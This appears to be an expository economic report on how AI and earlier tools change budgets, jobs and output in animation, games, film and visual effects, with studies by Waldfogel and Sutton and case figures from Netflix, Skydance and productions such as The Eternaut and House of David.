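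Budgets rose, although Blinn's law is only about computer time and would still hold if they had fallen. *Toy Story* cost about $30 million, or roughly $60 million in 2024 prices, while *Inside Out 2* cost $200 million. Faster rendering may have contributed to the increase, since a more detailed picture also needs people to model the extra objects, such as leaves, and light the scene.

Some animators who had worked on hand-drawn films faced job or pay cuts even as spending rose. In 2001, as computer animation grew more popular, Disney told its 71 animators in Burbank that only 38 would keep their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation*. Union officials said Disney's artists in Orlando faced a 30% pay cut. DreamWorks and Disney retrained many experienced animators, and the union opened a computer training lab, according to Animation World Network's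 *From Pencils to Pixels*.

Retraining was harder for people in other jobs. Kevin Koch, the union's president, said in Animation Magazine's *2D Animation Dead, Dying or Just Napping* (2003) that many jobs in drawn animation had no real equivalent on a computer. The closest job to cleaning up drawings was fixing places where digital objects passed through each other. He said this work was so technical that learning it was almost like starting again.

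### Game engines

A game engine is the software that draws a game's scenes, simulates its physics and gives designers tools for building levels. Studios once had to write their own, and some still do, but many now license one, such as Epic Games' Unreal Engine. Epic's standard royalty has been 5% of revenue above $1 million, so a studio whose game earns $10 million owes $450,000. That is enough to employ perhaps three or four programmers for a year. They could not write a comparable engine in that time, so a small studio saves a great deal by licensing one. Sandfall Interactive used Unreal Engine 5 for its low-budget *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*.

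The saving on large games is harder to estimate, because publishers seldom reveal what an engine of their own would have cost. Whatever they saved, AAA budgets remained very large. Much of a large team works on characters, levels and animation, which an engine does not supply. An engine that can display more detail may give artists more to make. Licensing probably reduced the need for engine programmers at some studios, but it also created jobs at the companies that sell engines. There is too little evidence to say which effect was larger.

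### Cheap cameras and more films

Cheaper tools can also lead to more works, often from people who previously could not afford to make any. The economist Joel Waldfogel studied this in American film in *Cinematic Explosion* (2015). A professional film camera had cost around $250,000, but by 2008 a $2,000 digital camera could shoot professional-quality video. Ed Burns made the feature *Newlyweds* (2011) for $9,000. Online services also gave film-makers a way to reach viewers without a cinema release.

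Waldfogel took 81,032 films made between 1980 and 2013 from the database IMDb and matched them with cinema takings, DVD charts, streaming catalogues, television schedules and reviews. He counted a film as independent if none of eight major studios helped produce it. The number of features and documentaries rose from a few hundred in 1980 to 2,000 just before 2000 and nearly 7,000 in 2012. Some of this rise may reflect IMDb becoming more complete, but submissions to the Sundance Film Festival also rose, from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008.

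The major studios did not add to this growth. They released fewer films in 2012 than in any year since the late 1980s, and reported an average production budget of about $100 million. A $250,000 camera is 0.25% of that budget, so cheaper cameras made little difference to them. Most of the extra films came from other producers, and few from established studios spending their savings on more films.

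Most of the new films found few viewers. Of roughly 6,000 made in 2010, only 534 reached cinemas. By late 2013, Netflix streamed 1,058 of the 2010 films, and Amazon, which accepted films more freely than other services, sold 1,230. About two-thirds of the features released in 2012 had no critic's review listed on IMDb.

A minority of independent films did well. Independent films' share of cinema takings rose from about 20% in the early 2000s to more than 40% in 2012, and their share of the weekly top-20 DVD charts rose from 20% to 50% between 2000 and 2012. The number of films with a critics' score of at least 87 out of 100 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes also rose, from about 35 a year in the mid-1990s to about 80 a year after 2003.

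Waldfogel's explanation is that nobody can reliably predict a hit. Suppose the cost of making a film falls from $1 million to $100,000. If backers could forecast perfectly, the newly affordable films would all earn between those two amounts, so none would be a great success. In reality, perhaps one film in ten pays for itself, and a film that backers expect to earn $200,000 will occasionally earn $20 million. More attempts therefore produce more hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, applied the same reasoning to music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that the benefit from the new music could be more than ten times what it would be if people could identify the best music in advance.

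The film results probably overstate the success of cheap films, because Waldfogel's definition of "independent" includes some expensive ones. *The Hunger Games* (2012) would count, although Lionsgate spent about $80 million on it. It is also unclear how much of the growth came from lower production costs, because online distribution spread at the same time as digital cameras.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

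Earlier animation tools automated narrow steps and relied on artists to do the steps before them. The Xerox camera copied an animator's drawing, CAPS helped someone colour it, and rendering software needed a scene that artists had built and lit. When these steps became cheaper, a studio that wanted richer pictures still needed people to draw, model and animate them.

A generative model can design, draw, colour and light a finished image in one step from a written description. If studios can use the image unchanged, AI could replace animators and modellers whose work survived the earlier changes. If artists have to correct most of it to fit the rest of the film, the effect will be closer to that of CAPS.

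Disney is also an unusually favourable example. It survived each change, and there are fewer detailed histories of studios that cut costs and closed anyway. It also owned its films and set their budgets, so it could choose to spend a saving on hundreds of multiplane shots. An effects supplier with a fixed-price bid can use a saving to improve the shots in its contract, but only the client can order more.

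## How much AI can save and where the saving can go

A tool that halves the cost of one task takes much less than half off a film's budget, because most of the money is spent on other things. The size of the saving can be calculated from a few quantities, but who gets it is harder to predict because that depends on demand, competition and how badly the company needs cash.

### The arithmetic of a saving

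The *exposed share* of a budget, s, is the fraction spent on tasks that AI can speed up or take over. AI removes a fraction r of that spending. It also brings new costs, k, because someone has to pay for the tools, discard bad output, check the rest and clear it legally. If k is also a share of the budget, the *net saving* is:

net saving = s × r − k

Suppose a film costs $100 million and AI can help with tasks that make up 30% of that. If AI halves the cost of those tasks but adds costs worth 3% of the budget, the net saving is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.12 of the budget, or $12 million. These numbers are invented, but AI can sometimes halve the cost of suitable work. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that 17 minutes of AI-assisted footage in a documentary series had cost half as much (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*).

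The table varies the example. The anime rows use the shares in Fuzi's breakdown of an ordinary episode.

| Case | s | r | k | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example film | 30% | 50% | 3% | 12% |
| Film with few exposed tasks | 10% | 50% | 3% | 2% |
| Anime in-betweens drawn for nothing | 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Anime layouts, key frames, animation direction, in-betweens and colouring at half cost | 36% | 50% | 3% | 15% |
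| Every item in a budget at half cost | 100% | 50% | 3% | 47% |

A mediocre tool that helps with a third of the budget saves more than a perfect one that only draws in-betweens. AI can also lose money. In the example film, it has to remove more than 10% of the exposed spending to save more than it costs. If only 5% of the budget were exposed and k stayed at 3%, it would have to remove more than 60% of that spending. In practice k would probably fall too, but less than proportionally, because a legal review may take nearly as long for ten shots as for a hundred.

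The saving is a smaller percentage of a game's total budget once marketing is included. If a publisher spends $150 million developing a game and $100 million marketing it, both within the ranges that one publisher gave the CMA, a 12% saving on development is $18 million, or about 7% of the total.

r measures money, not time. Faster work may not save an employer money if its artists are on salary, and it doesn't save a film studio money if the studio has already signed a fixed-price bid for the work.

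### Katzenberg's forecast

In November 2023 Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, made the best-known forecast of what AI would save. He told a conference in Singapore that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and that in three years it would take less than 10% of that. Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) reported this as a cut in cost, while Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* reported it as a cut in time or labour.

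Five hundred artists working for five years make 2,500 artist-years. If Katzenberg meant a tenth of that total, the work would take 250 artist-years. If he meant a tenth of the artists and also a tenth of the time, 50 people would finish in six months, which is 25 artist-years.

A 90% cut in cost would be harder still. AI can't remove more than all of the exposed spending, so r is at most 1, and k is never negative. The net saving therefore can't be larger than s, so a 90% cut requires at least 90% of the budget to be exposed. At exactly 90%, AI would have to remove all of the exposed spending without adding any costs. If it added costs equal to 3% of the budget, the exposed share would have to be at least 93%.

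An animated film's budget also covers a voice cast, music, producers and computers. If labour is 65% of the budget, as Vitrina estimated for visual effects, removing nine-tenths of the labour saves 58.5% before any added costs. A $200 million film such as *Inside Out 2* would still cost $83 million.

A director could still make a good animated film for a tenth of the usual price by choosing a story that needs less work, as with *Flow*. The formula applies to making the same film for less money, and Katzenberg's comparison also implies that the film stays the same.

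Katzenberg's three years ran out in November 2026. In September he stood by the forecast in an essay, although Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, wrote that his earlier predictions had missed the mark. Sarandos reported a 50% saving on selected footage in a documentary, well short of 90% off a whole animated feature.

### Why faster tasks need not mean more finished works

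Even a large gain in speed may add little to the number of finished works. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured this for software in 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much coding. But a programmer also has to decide what to build, test it and get other people to approve it. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, and everything else took as long as before, coding 2.8 times as fast would raise the number of releases by 30%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and the real causes may be more complicated, but the example illustrates how much the other steps can limit the increase in releases.

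A pipeline has the same problem. Imagine an effects supplier whose artists complete 20 shots a week, with a supervisor who has time to approve 25. If AI doubles the artists' output to 40, the supplier delivers 25 finished shots a week, 25% more than before. It could then cut the artists' hours or have them try more versions of each shot. More versions might improve the film but would not increase the number of films made.

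David Ellison, who runs the film and television company Skydance, said in March 2026 that making a whole movie 15 or 20 times and testing the versions on audiences would lead to better stories (Barmack, 2026, *David Ellison's AI Plan*). To fit 20 versions into one film's present budget, each could cost no more than 5% of it on average. The studio would do much more production but still have only one film to release.

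Viewers have limited time, so there is a parallel here with software's weak downloads. Netflix (2026) told investors in July that viewing hours had grown 2% in the first half of the year, while it expected its content expense to rise about 10% over the full year. The company responded that some hours are worth much more to it than others. That may be right, but spending more on content still does not bring a matching increase in viewing.

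### When a lower cost raises spending

The *elasticity of demand*, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in cost leads buyers to order about 0.5% more. If e is 1.5, they order about 1.5% more. Spending is the unit cost times the number of units. If e stays constant and the cost is multiplied by c, the amount ordered is multiplied by c to the power −e, so spending is multiplied by c to the power (1 − e). When costs fall, spending therefore rises only if e is greater than 1.

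The table applies this to the 12% saving, so c is 0.88. It starts from $100 million of production and assumes the supplier passes on the whole saving.

| Elasticity | Change in amount produced | Total spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 6.6% | $93.8 million |
| 1 | Up 13.6% | $100 million |
| 1.5 | Up 21.1% | $106.6 million |

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers put about half of the $12 million back into production and keep the rest. With an elasticity of 1.5, they put all of it back and add another $6.6 million. The formula does not distinguish between extra production that adds shots to the same film and extra production that makes more films.

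The difference matters to the people whose work AI does. The next table compares several ways of using the money in the middle case, where total spending stays at $100 million. The first row gives the budget before AI. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Use of the saving | Exposed tasks | Added AI costs | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Retained | 15 | 3 | 70 | 88 |
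| More films of the same kind | 17 | 3 | 80 | 100 |
| Other parts of the same film | 15 | 3 | 82 | 100 |
| More of the exposed tasks in the same film | 25 | 5 | 70 | 100 |

If the studio uses the saving to make more films of the same kind, spending on the exposed tasks still falls by more than 40%, because each film needs half as much of that work. If it instead orders more of the exposed tasks, such as extra effects shots, spending on them falls by only a sixth. The artists who do these tasks may still be worse off than colleagues in other departments, even though the studio has reinvested the whole saving.

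Output would have to double for extra films alone to bring spending on the exposed tasks back to $30 million. With a 12% fall in cost, that requires an elasticity of about 5.4. An elasticity just above 1 would increase the industry's total spending but would not protect the people whose work is automated.

### Automation, jobs and competition

In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen used demand to explain why automation sometimes adds jobs. Employment in the American cotton textile, steel and car industries grew for decades while machines sharply reduced the labour needed for each unit, and later fell. Bessen argues that high prices had at first kept many people from buying as much as they wanted, so as prices fell, demand grew faster than productivity. Once most people had enough cloth, lower prices increased sales only a little, and further productivity gains reduced employment.

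It's hard to say which stage film and games have reached. The slow growth in Netflix's viewing hours suggests that many people already watch about as much as they want to. But audiences may still want better pictures, and directors still want shots they can't afford. Hours could be near their limit while quality still has room to improve, in which case it would make sense to spend the saving on improving the same works.

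An August 2025 post on Econlib, an economics website, applied similar reasoning to AI art. It argued that when pictures become almost free, people mostly use them for things they would never have paid an artist to draw, such as a cartoon of a bowling team, so these pictures neither create work for artists nor take it away. Artists lose work when a buyer values the AI version almost as much as theirs. The post predicted that human artists would keep the most valuable commissions because AI was bad at understanding instructions, an assumption that no longer holds up well. A commenter asked what would happen if AI also took the higher end of the market. But the main argument still holds, and is a reason to be wary of counting AI-made pictures as evidence that demand for artists is growing.

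Competition may keep budgets high even where demand is weak. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies win customers by spending more before the first sale, for instance on advertising or research. When such a market grows, the leading companies raise this fixed spending, which makes it harder for others to catch up. Films and large games fit the description well, because most of their cost comes before release and doesn't depend on how many people buy them.

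On Sutton's account, the size of the market and customers' response to quality decide how much companies spend, so a tool that makes quality cheaper for everyone need not reduce budgets. Suppose two studios are making rival films for $100 million each, and AI saves each of them $12 million. If one keeps the money and the other spends it on another battle scene, the second may draw away some of the first one's audience. Both therefore have a reason to spend the money, and they end up with better films, the same budgets and no more profit than before. This would also help explain why studios used faster computers for more detailed pictures instead of shorter rendering times.

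The argument is weaker when extra spending doesn't attract a larger audience. A children's series with loyal viewers may gain no viewers from more detailed backgrounds. A company short of cash may have to keep the saving and accept that a rival's film will look better.

### What people in the industry expect

James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, is among those who expect reinvestment. In a podcast interview in April 2025, he said the cost of effects had to fall by half for studios to keep making the kind of film he likes. He wanted effects companies to have the same people finish each shot twice as fast and move on to the next one, rather than lay off half their staff. Cameron has an interest in the subject because he joined the board of Stability AI, which develops image models, in 2024.

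For everyone to stay employed under Cameron's plan, clients would have to order twice as many shots. At half the price, they could do so without spending more, which is the case where elasticity is 1. A director like Cameron could easily think of extra shots, but the studio paying for them might prefer a cheaper film.

Sarandos also expects reinvestment, but across Netflix's whole catalogue. He said in July 2026 that savings "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", which he expects to increase viewing and then revenue and profit. He also said that some productions would have had to scale back important shots without AI, so part of the saving may never appear as unspent money in a budget.

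Ellison argued that AI could make budgets "more digestible" and so persuade studios to risk backing original ideas from first-time film-makers, according to *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026). On an earnings call in November 2026, he said that Cameron made *The Terminator* for $4 million in 1983 and that the same film, shot for shot, would cost $60 million to $70 million today.

General inflation explains only part of that increase. American prices have a little more than tripled since 1983, which would turn $4 million into about $13 million. A 12% saving would bring a $65 million film down to $57 million, which is unlikely to change a studio's mind about an unknown director. AI would have to save 80% to bring it back to $13 million. Waldfogel's evidence on digital cameras suggests that people make many more films, and more hits, when costs fall drastically, but Ellison would need a much larger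 saving than the example film's to get that effect.

People who expect staff cuts often base their view on the same gains in speed. They often cite Katzenberg's forecast, because a film that needs a tenth of the artists would leave the other nine-tenths without work. Context's *Hollywood animation, VFX unions fight AI job cut threat* described a January 2024 study by the consultancy CVL Economics, commissioned by groups representing animators and other artists. The study found that 75% of industry executives had eliminated, reduced or consolidated jobs after introducing AI. About a third expected AI to displace 3D modellers by 2026, and around 15% considered storyboard artists, illustrators and animators vulnerable in the near term.

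Adam Fowler, who wrote the study, estimated that AI would disrupt more than 100,000 of the 550,000 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or about 18%, though "disrupt" can mean a changed job as well as a lost one. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist on the Animation Guild's AI committee, worried that executives would lay off artists if AI was faster and cheaper, even if the art got worse. This is a serious problem for the view that studios will reinvest their savings, because a studio may keep the money and accept lower quality as well.

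Katzenberg does not consider his forecast gloomy. In 2023 he called AI a new kind of paintbrush or camera, according to TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*. In his 2026 essay, he predicted that lower costs would lead to more films, bolder risks and new kinds of storytelling. He compared artists with the musicians who played in cinemas during silent films. The musicians' jobs never came back, but recorded sound created work for composers, sound designers and engineers. As Lang pointed out, Katzenberg mostly left open what happens to displaced artists. His investment firm also backs Cartwheel, a company that makes AI tools for animators.

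Others think competition from outside the studios will matter more than how studios use the saving. Doug Shapiro, a media analyst, has argued that cheap works made with AI could take audiences away from expensive ones. If that happens, studios will expect less income from a film and will budget less for it. A studio could then reinvest every dollar it saved and still spend less than before. Cheaper video made without AI already competes strongly for attention. Skydance (2026) told its shareholders that it was second only to YouTube among media distributors by share of American television viewing.

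Some industry veterans expect only small savings. Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, said in June 2025 that film and television with high production values was becoming more expensive and that "you can't really depend on AI too much" (Lake, 2025, *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*). Jennifer Turner, a former television executive at Sony, said the streaming companies' rush for customers had driven up the cost of story rights and well-known talent, as well as the scale of productions. Rob Rosenberg, formerly of the cable network Showtime, said streaming companies had sometimes paid ten times what they needed to win a project.

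Turner and Rosenberg are saying, in effect, that s in the formula is small. AI may lower the price of a crowd scene, but not a star's fee or a rival's bid for the rights to a novel. A company that saves on effects has more money for the next bidding war, so part of the saving could end up with stars and rights holders. Rosenberg also said the industry had not yet produced a proof of concept that would persuade everyone to adopt AI. That objection is out of date, since Netflix's partners had used generative AI on about 300 titles by July 2026, but the point about stars and rights is as strong as before.

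### What Netflix has said and spent

Netflix can afford to reinvest its savings, as it forecast revenue of $51 billion to $51.4 billion for 2026, up 13% to 14%. The Decoder's *Netflix's 300 AI productions show how fast the technology is spreading* took Sarandos's remarks to mean that savings would probably not shrink the company's $20 billion content budget.

The company's spending is consistent with that, but it was rising long before AI could have saved much. Sarandos told investors that content expense would grow about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the past five years and 14% over the past decade. Gerut reported that content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026. The 2026 increase would be about 17%, so Gerut's figures and Sarandos's probably measure different things. Accountants usually spread the expense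 of a series over the years in which people watch it, while the company pays much of the cash up front.

The money may also go to something other than films and series. Netflix expects to spend about 5% of its content budget this year on live programming, such as sport and comedy events, and said that this contributed to the faster growth in spending. Children's animated series take a similar share and bring in eight times as many viewing hours, but live events attract new subscribers and advertisers. If Netflix saves money on effects and spends it on a boxing match, Sarandos can truthfully say that the company has reinvested in content, but effects artists would not benefit.

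Netflix is also keeping more of its revenue as profit. Sarandos said it increases content spending more slowly than revenue. On a base of $17.1 billion, the difference between 10% and 13.5% growth is about $600 million a year. The company expected its operating income to rise by more than 20%. In the second quarter it spent a record $4.7 billion on share buybacks, helped by a $2.8 billion fee it received after its planned merger with Warner Bros. Discovery collapsed.

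So Netflix will probably spend some of its savings elsewhere and keep the rest. Its spending totals cannot confirm Sarandos's forecast, because they don't show what the company would have spent without AI. Better evidence would be the number of comparable series it makes for a given sum, or the number of effects shots in each series.

### What Skydance has said and planned

Skydance has less freedom over where its savings go because of its debt. Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $111 billion in October 2026, and the combined company, now called Skydance, has $87 billion of debt, according to *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (Lang, 2026). At an illustrative interest rate of 6%, that debt would cost $5.2 billion a year.

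On 9 November the company set out how it would save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Lang gave the main items:

| Area | Annual saving | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Combining departments, cutting duplicate jobs and office space, using AI for administration |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming systems and technical teams, using AI to write code |
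| Suppliers and contractors | $1.4 billion | Using fewer suppliers and negotiating lower prices |
| Marketing | $1 billion | Combining campaigns and spending less on promotion |

Skydance did not say how much of the $6 billion would come from AI or from labour. Most of the methods are common after a merger, and many do not require AI. Ellison also indicated that the forecasts did not yet include possible AI savings in film production. The $6 billion therefore cannot be used to estimate what AI saves on a film.

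Skydance has been clearer about where spare cash will go. 中金在线's *Skydance(SKYD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call, reports that the company will use cash left after reinvestment and the current dividend to repay debt until its net debt is no more than three times its annual earnings, on a measure that leaves out interest and tax. It aims to reach that target by the end of 2029. It expects to reach 30% of the planned annual savings by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028, and to spend $4 billion in cash to achieve the savings.

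Reinvestment comes before debt in that order, but Skydance decides how much to reinvest, and its debt gives it a strong reason to reinvest little. Manfredi (2026), in *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?*, reported that experts doubted the company could meet its financial targets without further cuts or asset sales. Skydance has already offered employees buyouts and confirmed layoffs.

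Ellison's record at Paramount before the merger is more encouraging for those who expect reinvestment. In November 2025 Paramount raised its target for cost savings to $3 billion, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Posts Q3 Loss of $257 Million in First Earnings Post-Skydance Deal*. It also planned to increase content spending by $1.5 billion, according to the headline of Broadcast's *Paramount Skydance to up content spend by $1.5bn in 2026*, and expected to double its film releases in 2026, to 15. However, Ellison had much less debt to repay then than he has now.

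The new company also has ambitious production plans. *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt* (Cheng, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) covered its launch in October. Skydance must spend some of this money whether or not AI makes films cheaper, because its commitments to regulators include an extra $300 million a year for production in the United States. That equals 5% of the savings it hopes to make.

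## Visual effects: shots that budgets used to rule out

In visual effects, AI sometimes lets a production include a shot it could not otherwise afford. Netflix and a few directors have described such shots, which are the clearest support for the view that studios will use AI to improve their work rather than cut budgets. But nearly all the figures come from companies that bought the shots or sell the tools, and nobody has published a full comparison with conventional effects.

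### What the tools do

To cut a moving figure out of a four-second shot by hand (rotoscoping), an artist has to adjust its outline through 96 frames. Given the footage and a rough mark on the figure, an AI tool produces a matte (a black-and-white image that separates the figure from the background) for each frame. The artist still has to repair hair, blurred hands and edges that flicker.

One artist quoted in Narayan, Nairn and colleagues' *The Limits of Disruption* said AI gets "about 75 percent of the way there" with rotoscoping. That may not save 75% of the hours, because the last quarter includes the hardest edges. The saving in money may be smaller still. Effects companies send much of this work to India and other countries with lower wages, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. If a $1 million effects bid included 2,000 hours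 of rotoscoping at $10 an hour, removing three-quarters of those hours would save $15,000, or 1.5% of the bid.

Clean-up removes wires, microphones and modern street signs. The artist marks the unwanted object, and the tool uses the surrounding pixels and neighbouring frames to estimate what was behind it. With a tool called CopyCat, an artist corrects a few frames by hand and uses them to train a small model that makes the same correction in the rest of the shot. The artist has to check that the patch moves with the camera and matches the grain of the picture. Because CopyCat is trained on the artist's own material, it avoids some of the copyright doubts about models trained on other people's work.

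In crowd extension, a production films a few real people and uses AI to fill the space behind them. The set of *The Old Stories: Moses* (2026), a three-part Amazon series starring Ben Kingsley, had room for only 20 extras, so its director, Jon Erwin, used AI to add hundreds more. An artist has to check for repeated faces, people who walk through each other and shadows that fall the wrong way. The crowd also has to stay consistent from one camera angle to another.

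De-ageing uses a model that learns an actor's younger face from earlier pictures and puts it on the actor's performance, matching the expression, angle and light. Artists then correct the eyes, mouth and neck. Changing the face does not make an older actor move like a young one. In Narayan and colleagues' study, an artist given the pseudonym Ellis tried a generative tool for replacing faces and got a slightly different face in each shot.

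An establishing shot shows the audience where a scene takes place, such as a city seen from the air. To make one, an artist can give a model a written description and concept art and get back a few seconds of video. In TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, Erwin said the makers of Amazon's biblical series *House of David* combined image generators, video generators and tools that increase resolution.

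Generated video is hard to revise because the model produces a single flat picture. In a conventional shot the buildings, smoke and light are on separate layers, so an artist can thin the smoke without changing anything else. Generative tools "bake everything together", as Ellis put it, so an artist who asks the model for less smoke may get different buildings too.

The files can also fall short of film standards. Another artist in the study, Remy, said the image models she used worked best at around 720p, a resolution with about a ninth as many pixels as 4K video. She often had to convert footage to 8-bit files, which store 256 levels of each colour. Film effects use files with far more levels, so a colourist can darken a bright sky without losing the clouds. Remy spoke in the first half of 2025, and tools have improved since.

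### The published cases

In the best-known cases, some figures are for a single scene and others are for a whole episode or film.

| Work | AI footage | Time | Cost | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Here* (2024) | Lead actors' younger faces | Not given | About $45 million for the whole film | Nobody |
| *The Eternaut* (2025) | One building collapse | A tenth of the usual time | About a tenth of the usual cost | Netflix and its own effects company |
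| *House of David*, season 1 (2025) | 73 of about 850 effects shots | One scene in two weeks or so, not four to five months | Not given for the shots | The maker of one of the tools |
| *House of David*, season 2 (2025) | 350–400 shots | Not given | Under $5 million an episode, not $12–15 million | A director of two episodes |
| *The American Experiment* (2026) | 17 minutes | Half the usual time | Half the usual cost | Netflix |

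The makers of the Argentine science-fiction series *The Eternaut* wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, but they had already committed the whole budget and had ten days left, according to Kevin Baillie, head of studio at Eyeline, Netflix's effects and research company. Eyeline made the sequence with video models that anyone can license. Baillie said in TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX* that, by Eyeline's estimate, traditional effects would have cost about ten times as much. He attributed the result to how Eyeline's artists prepared the material they fed into the models.

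TVBEurope's *Netflix leadership discusses TF1 deal* reported Sarandos as saying that the sequence took a tenth of the time it would have taken with traditional tools, and that the show's budget could not have covered the traditional version. If Eyeline used all ten days, that version would have taken 100, which is plausible. The Brazilian supplier Miagui spent five months on 20 fully computer-generated shots for the same series, some of them with explosions and destruction, according to CGMeetup's *O ETERNAUTA VFX Breakdown by Miagui*. So the series could afford some destruction made with traditional tools, but its makers had run out of time and money when they asked for this collapse.

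A single collapse is also a small part of the effects in *The Eternaut*. In VFX Voice's *Boat Delivers a Flurry of Visual Effects for The Eternaut*, the supervisor at the supplier Boat explained that the company handled 360 shots and had to simulate snow in every one, because it does not snow in Buenos Aires. Even a 90% saving on the collapse would have made little difference to the total cost.

*House of David* used AI more widely, in 73 of about 850 effects shots in its first season, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. One scene tells the origin of the giant Goliath, with rain, mountains and winged angels. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes* reports a claim by Runway, which makes one of the tools, that the production finished the scene in a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. The same account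 puts the saving at "about five months", which is more than those figures imply.

Erwin, who created the series, said the first season employed 600 people and cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows (remarks collected by Chattaway in *Newsbites*). AI cannot be the reason for most of that low cost, because eleven in twelve effects shots did not use it.

The number of AI shots rose about fivefold in the second season. Jeff Thomas, who directed two of the episodes, told the Miami Herald that each cost less than $5 million, while studios had thought the show needed $12 million to $15 million. Erwin declined to disclose the budgets. The higher figure is what studios expected to pay for a show on the scale of *Game of Thrones*, so the gap of $7 million to $10 million includes all the producers' savings, not just those from AI. Erwin estimates that AI can do such work three to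 five times faster and at less than 30% of the cost.

AI also replaced work outside visual effects on *Moses*, a prequel to *House of David*. Erwin filmed all three episodes in a week on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of 100. Cardboard boxes stood in for the columns of an Egyptian palace, and AI covered them with carvings. He generated the water for the parting of the Red Sea in less than an hour, after trying 18 versions. A conventional production would have paid for locations, set builders and more extras. AI can therefore affect a much larger share of a live-action budget than the part spent on effects.

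When the Miami Herald asked about the displaced extras, Erwin replied that the series "would have never been made otherwise". The film-maker Justine Bateman rejects this kind of argument. According to TheWrap, she said that Hollywood already has more workers than jobs, so AI only helps chief executives who want wider profit margins. Erwin's account is plausible for *Moses*, which Amazon approved within weeks of his writing the script, after seeing a four-minute trailer made entirely with AI. It is less plausible for *House of David*, because Amazon wanted the series and could have paid for a more modest version.

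*Here*, directed by Robert Zemeckis, follows characters played by Tom Hanks and Robin Wright from their teens to old age. The effects company Metaphysic trained models on images of the two actors from earlier in their careers, and Zemeckis could watch the younger faces on a monitor while he filmed. The budget for the whole film was about $45 million, which is only an upper limit on the cost of the de-ageing. But the story depended on de-ageing, and the film could hardly have been made in this form if de-ageing had still cost as much as it did a few years earlier.

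In a more direct comparison, Sarandos said that the whole of *Pedro Páramo* (2024), a Netflix film with de-aged actors, cost about as much as the effects alone on *The Irishman* (2019). However, *The Irishman* lasts three and a half hours and shows several stars at younger ages for much of that time. Without the cost per minute of de-aged footage, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from better tools and how much from having less footage to de-age.

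The 17 minutes of footage that Sarandos said had cost half as much are in *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary about the United States. One shot shows George Washington on a balcony above a crowded colonial street. According to TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026), Sarandos was comparing the cost with "previous options", but he did not say whether those were conventional effects, a re-enactment with hundreds of people in costume, or something else. He also said that AI expanded the series in ways that "wouldn't have been feasible before". If so, at least some of the 17 minutes saved Netflix no money, because it would not have made them without AI.

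### Shots that would have been dropped

Most of the AI work on Netflix's 300 or so titles in 2026 was in post-production. In its July letter to shareholders, Netflix said that without AI, productions would "in some cases" have had to leave out key shots, while Sarandos said on the earnings call that this was true of "many of the cases". Netflix gave no count with either statement.

The figure of 300 shows that AI is widely used, but not how much it has changed, because a title could count for one sketch made before filming or for a whole battle. Netflix named three examples: *The American Experiment*, *Glory* from India and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil. Counting *The Eternaut*, three of its four best-known cases come from outside the United States. Baillie argued that AI particularly helps regional productions with smaller budgets. Netflix's claim is most believable for those productions,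 because a producer with an ordinary Argentine television budget is more likely to have to give up a shot of a collapsing building than the director of a $200 million film.

However, a production that cannot afford a shot can ask a supplier for a simpler version instead of dropping it. For a collapse, that version might use a cloud of dust, a shaking camera and people running, with the collapse itself hidden. Suppose the full shot costs $200,000 with conventional effects, the simpler version costs $60,000 and AI can make the full shot for $20,000. The effect of AI then depends on what the production would have done without it.

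| Without AI, the production would have | Change in its spending | Conventional work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the shot | Up $20,000 | None |
| Bought the simple version | Down $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Bought the full version | Down $180,000 | $200,000 |

If the production would otherwise have dropped the shot, using AI adds a little work and takes none away. If it would otherwise have bought the simple version, the audience gets a better shot, but a supplier loses $60,000 and the production can keep $40,000. In either case, Netflix would describe the shot as one that the budget had ruled out.

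To tell which shots were added because of AI and which ones suppliers would otherwise have made, researchers would need to compare the finished film and final invoices with records from before anyone proposed using AI: the list of planned shots, the suppliers' bids, and any cheaper versions the production considered. Netflix probably has much of this. Its effects company Scanline, which merged into Eyeline in 2025, worked with Miagui on *The Eternaut*.

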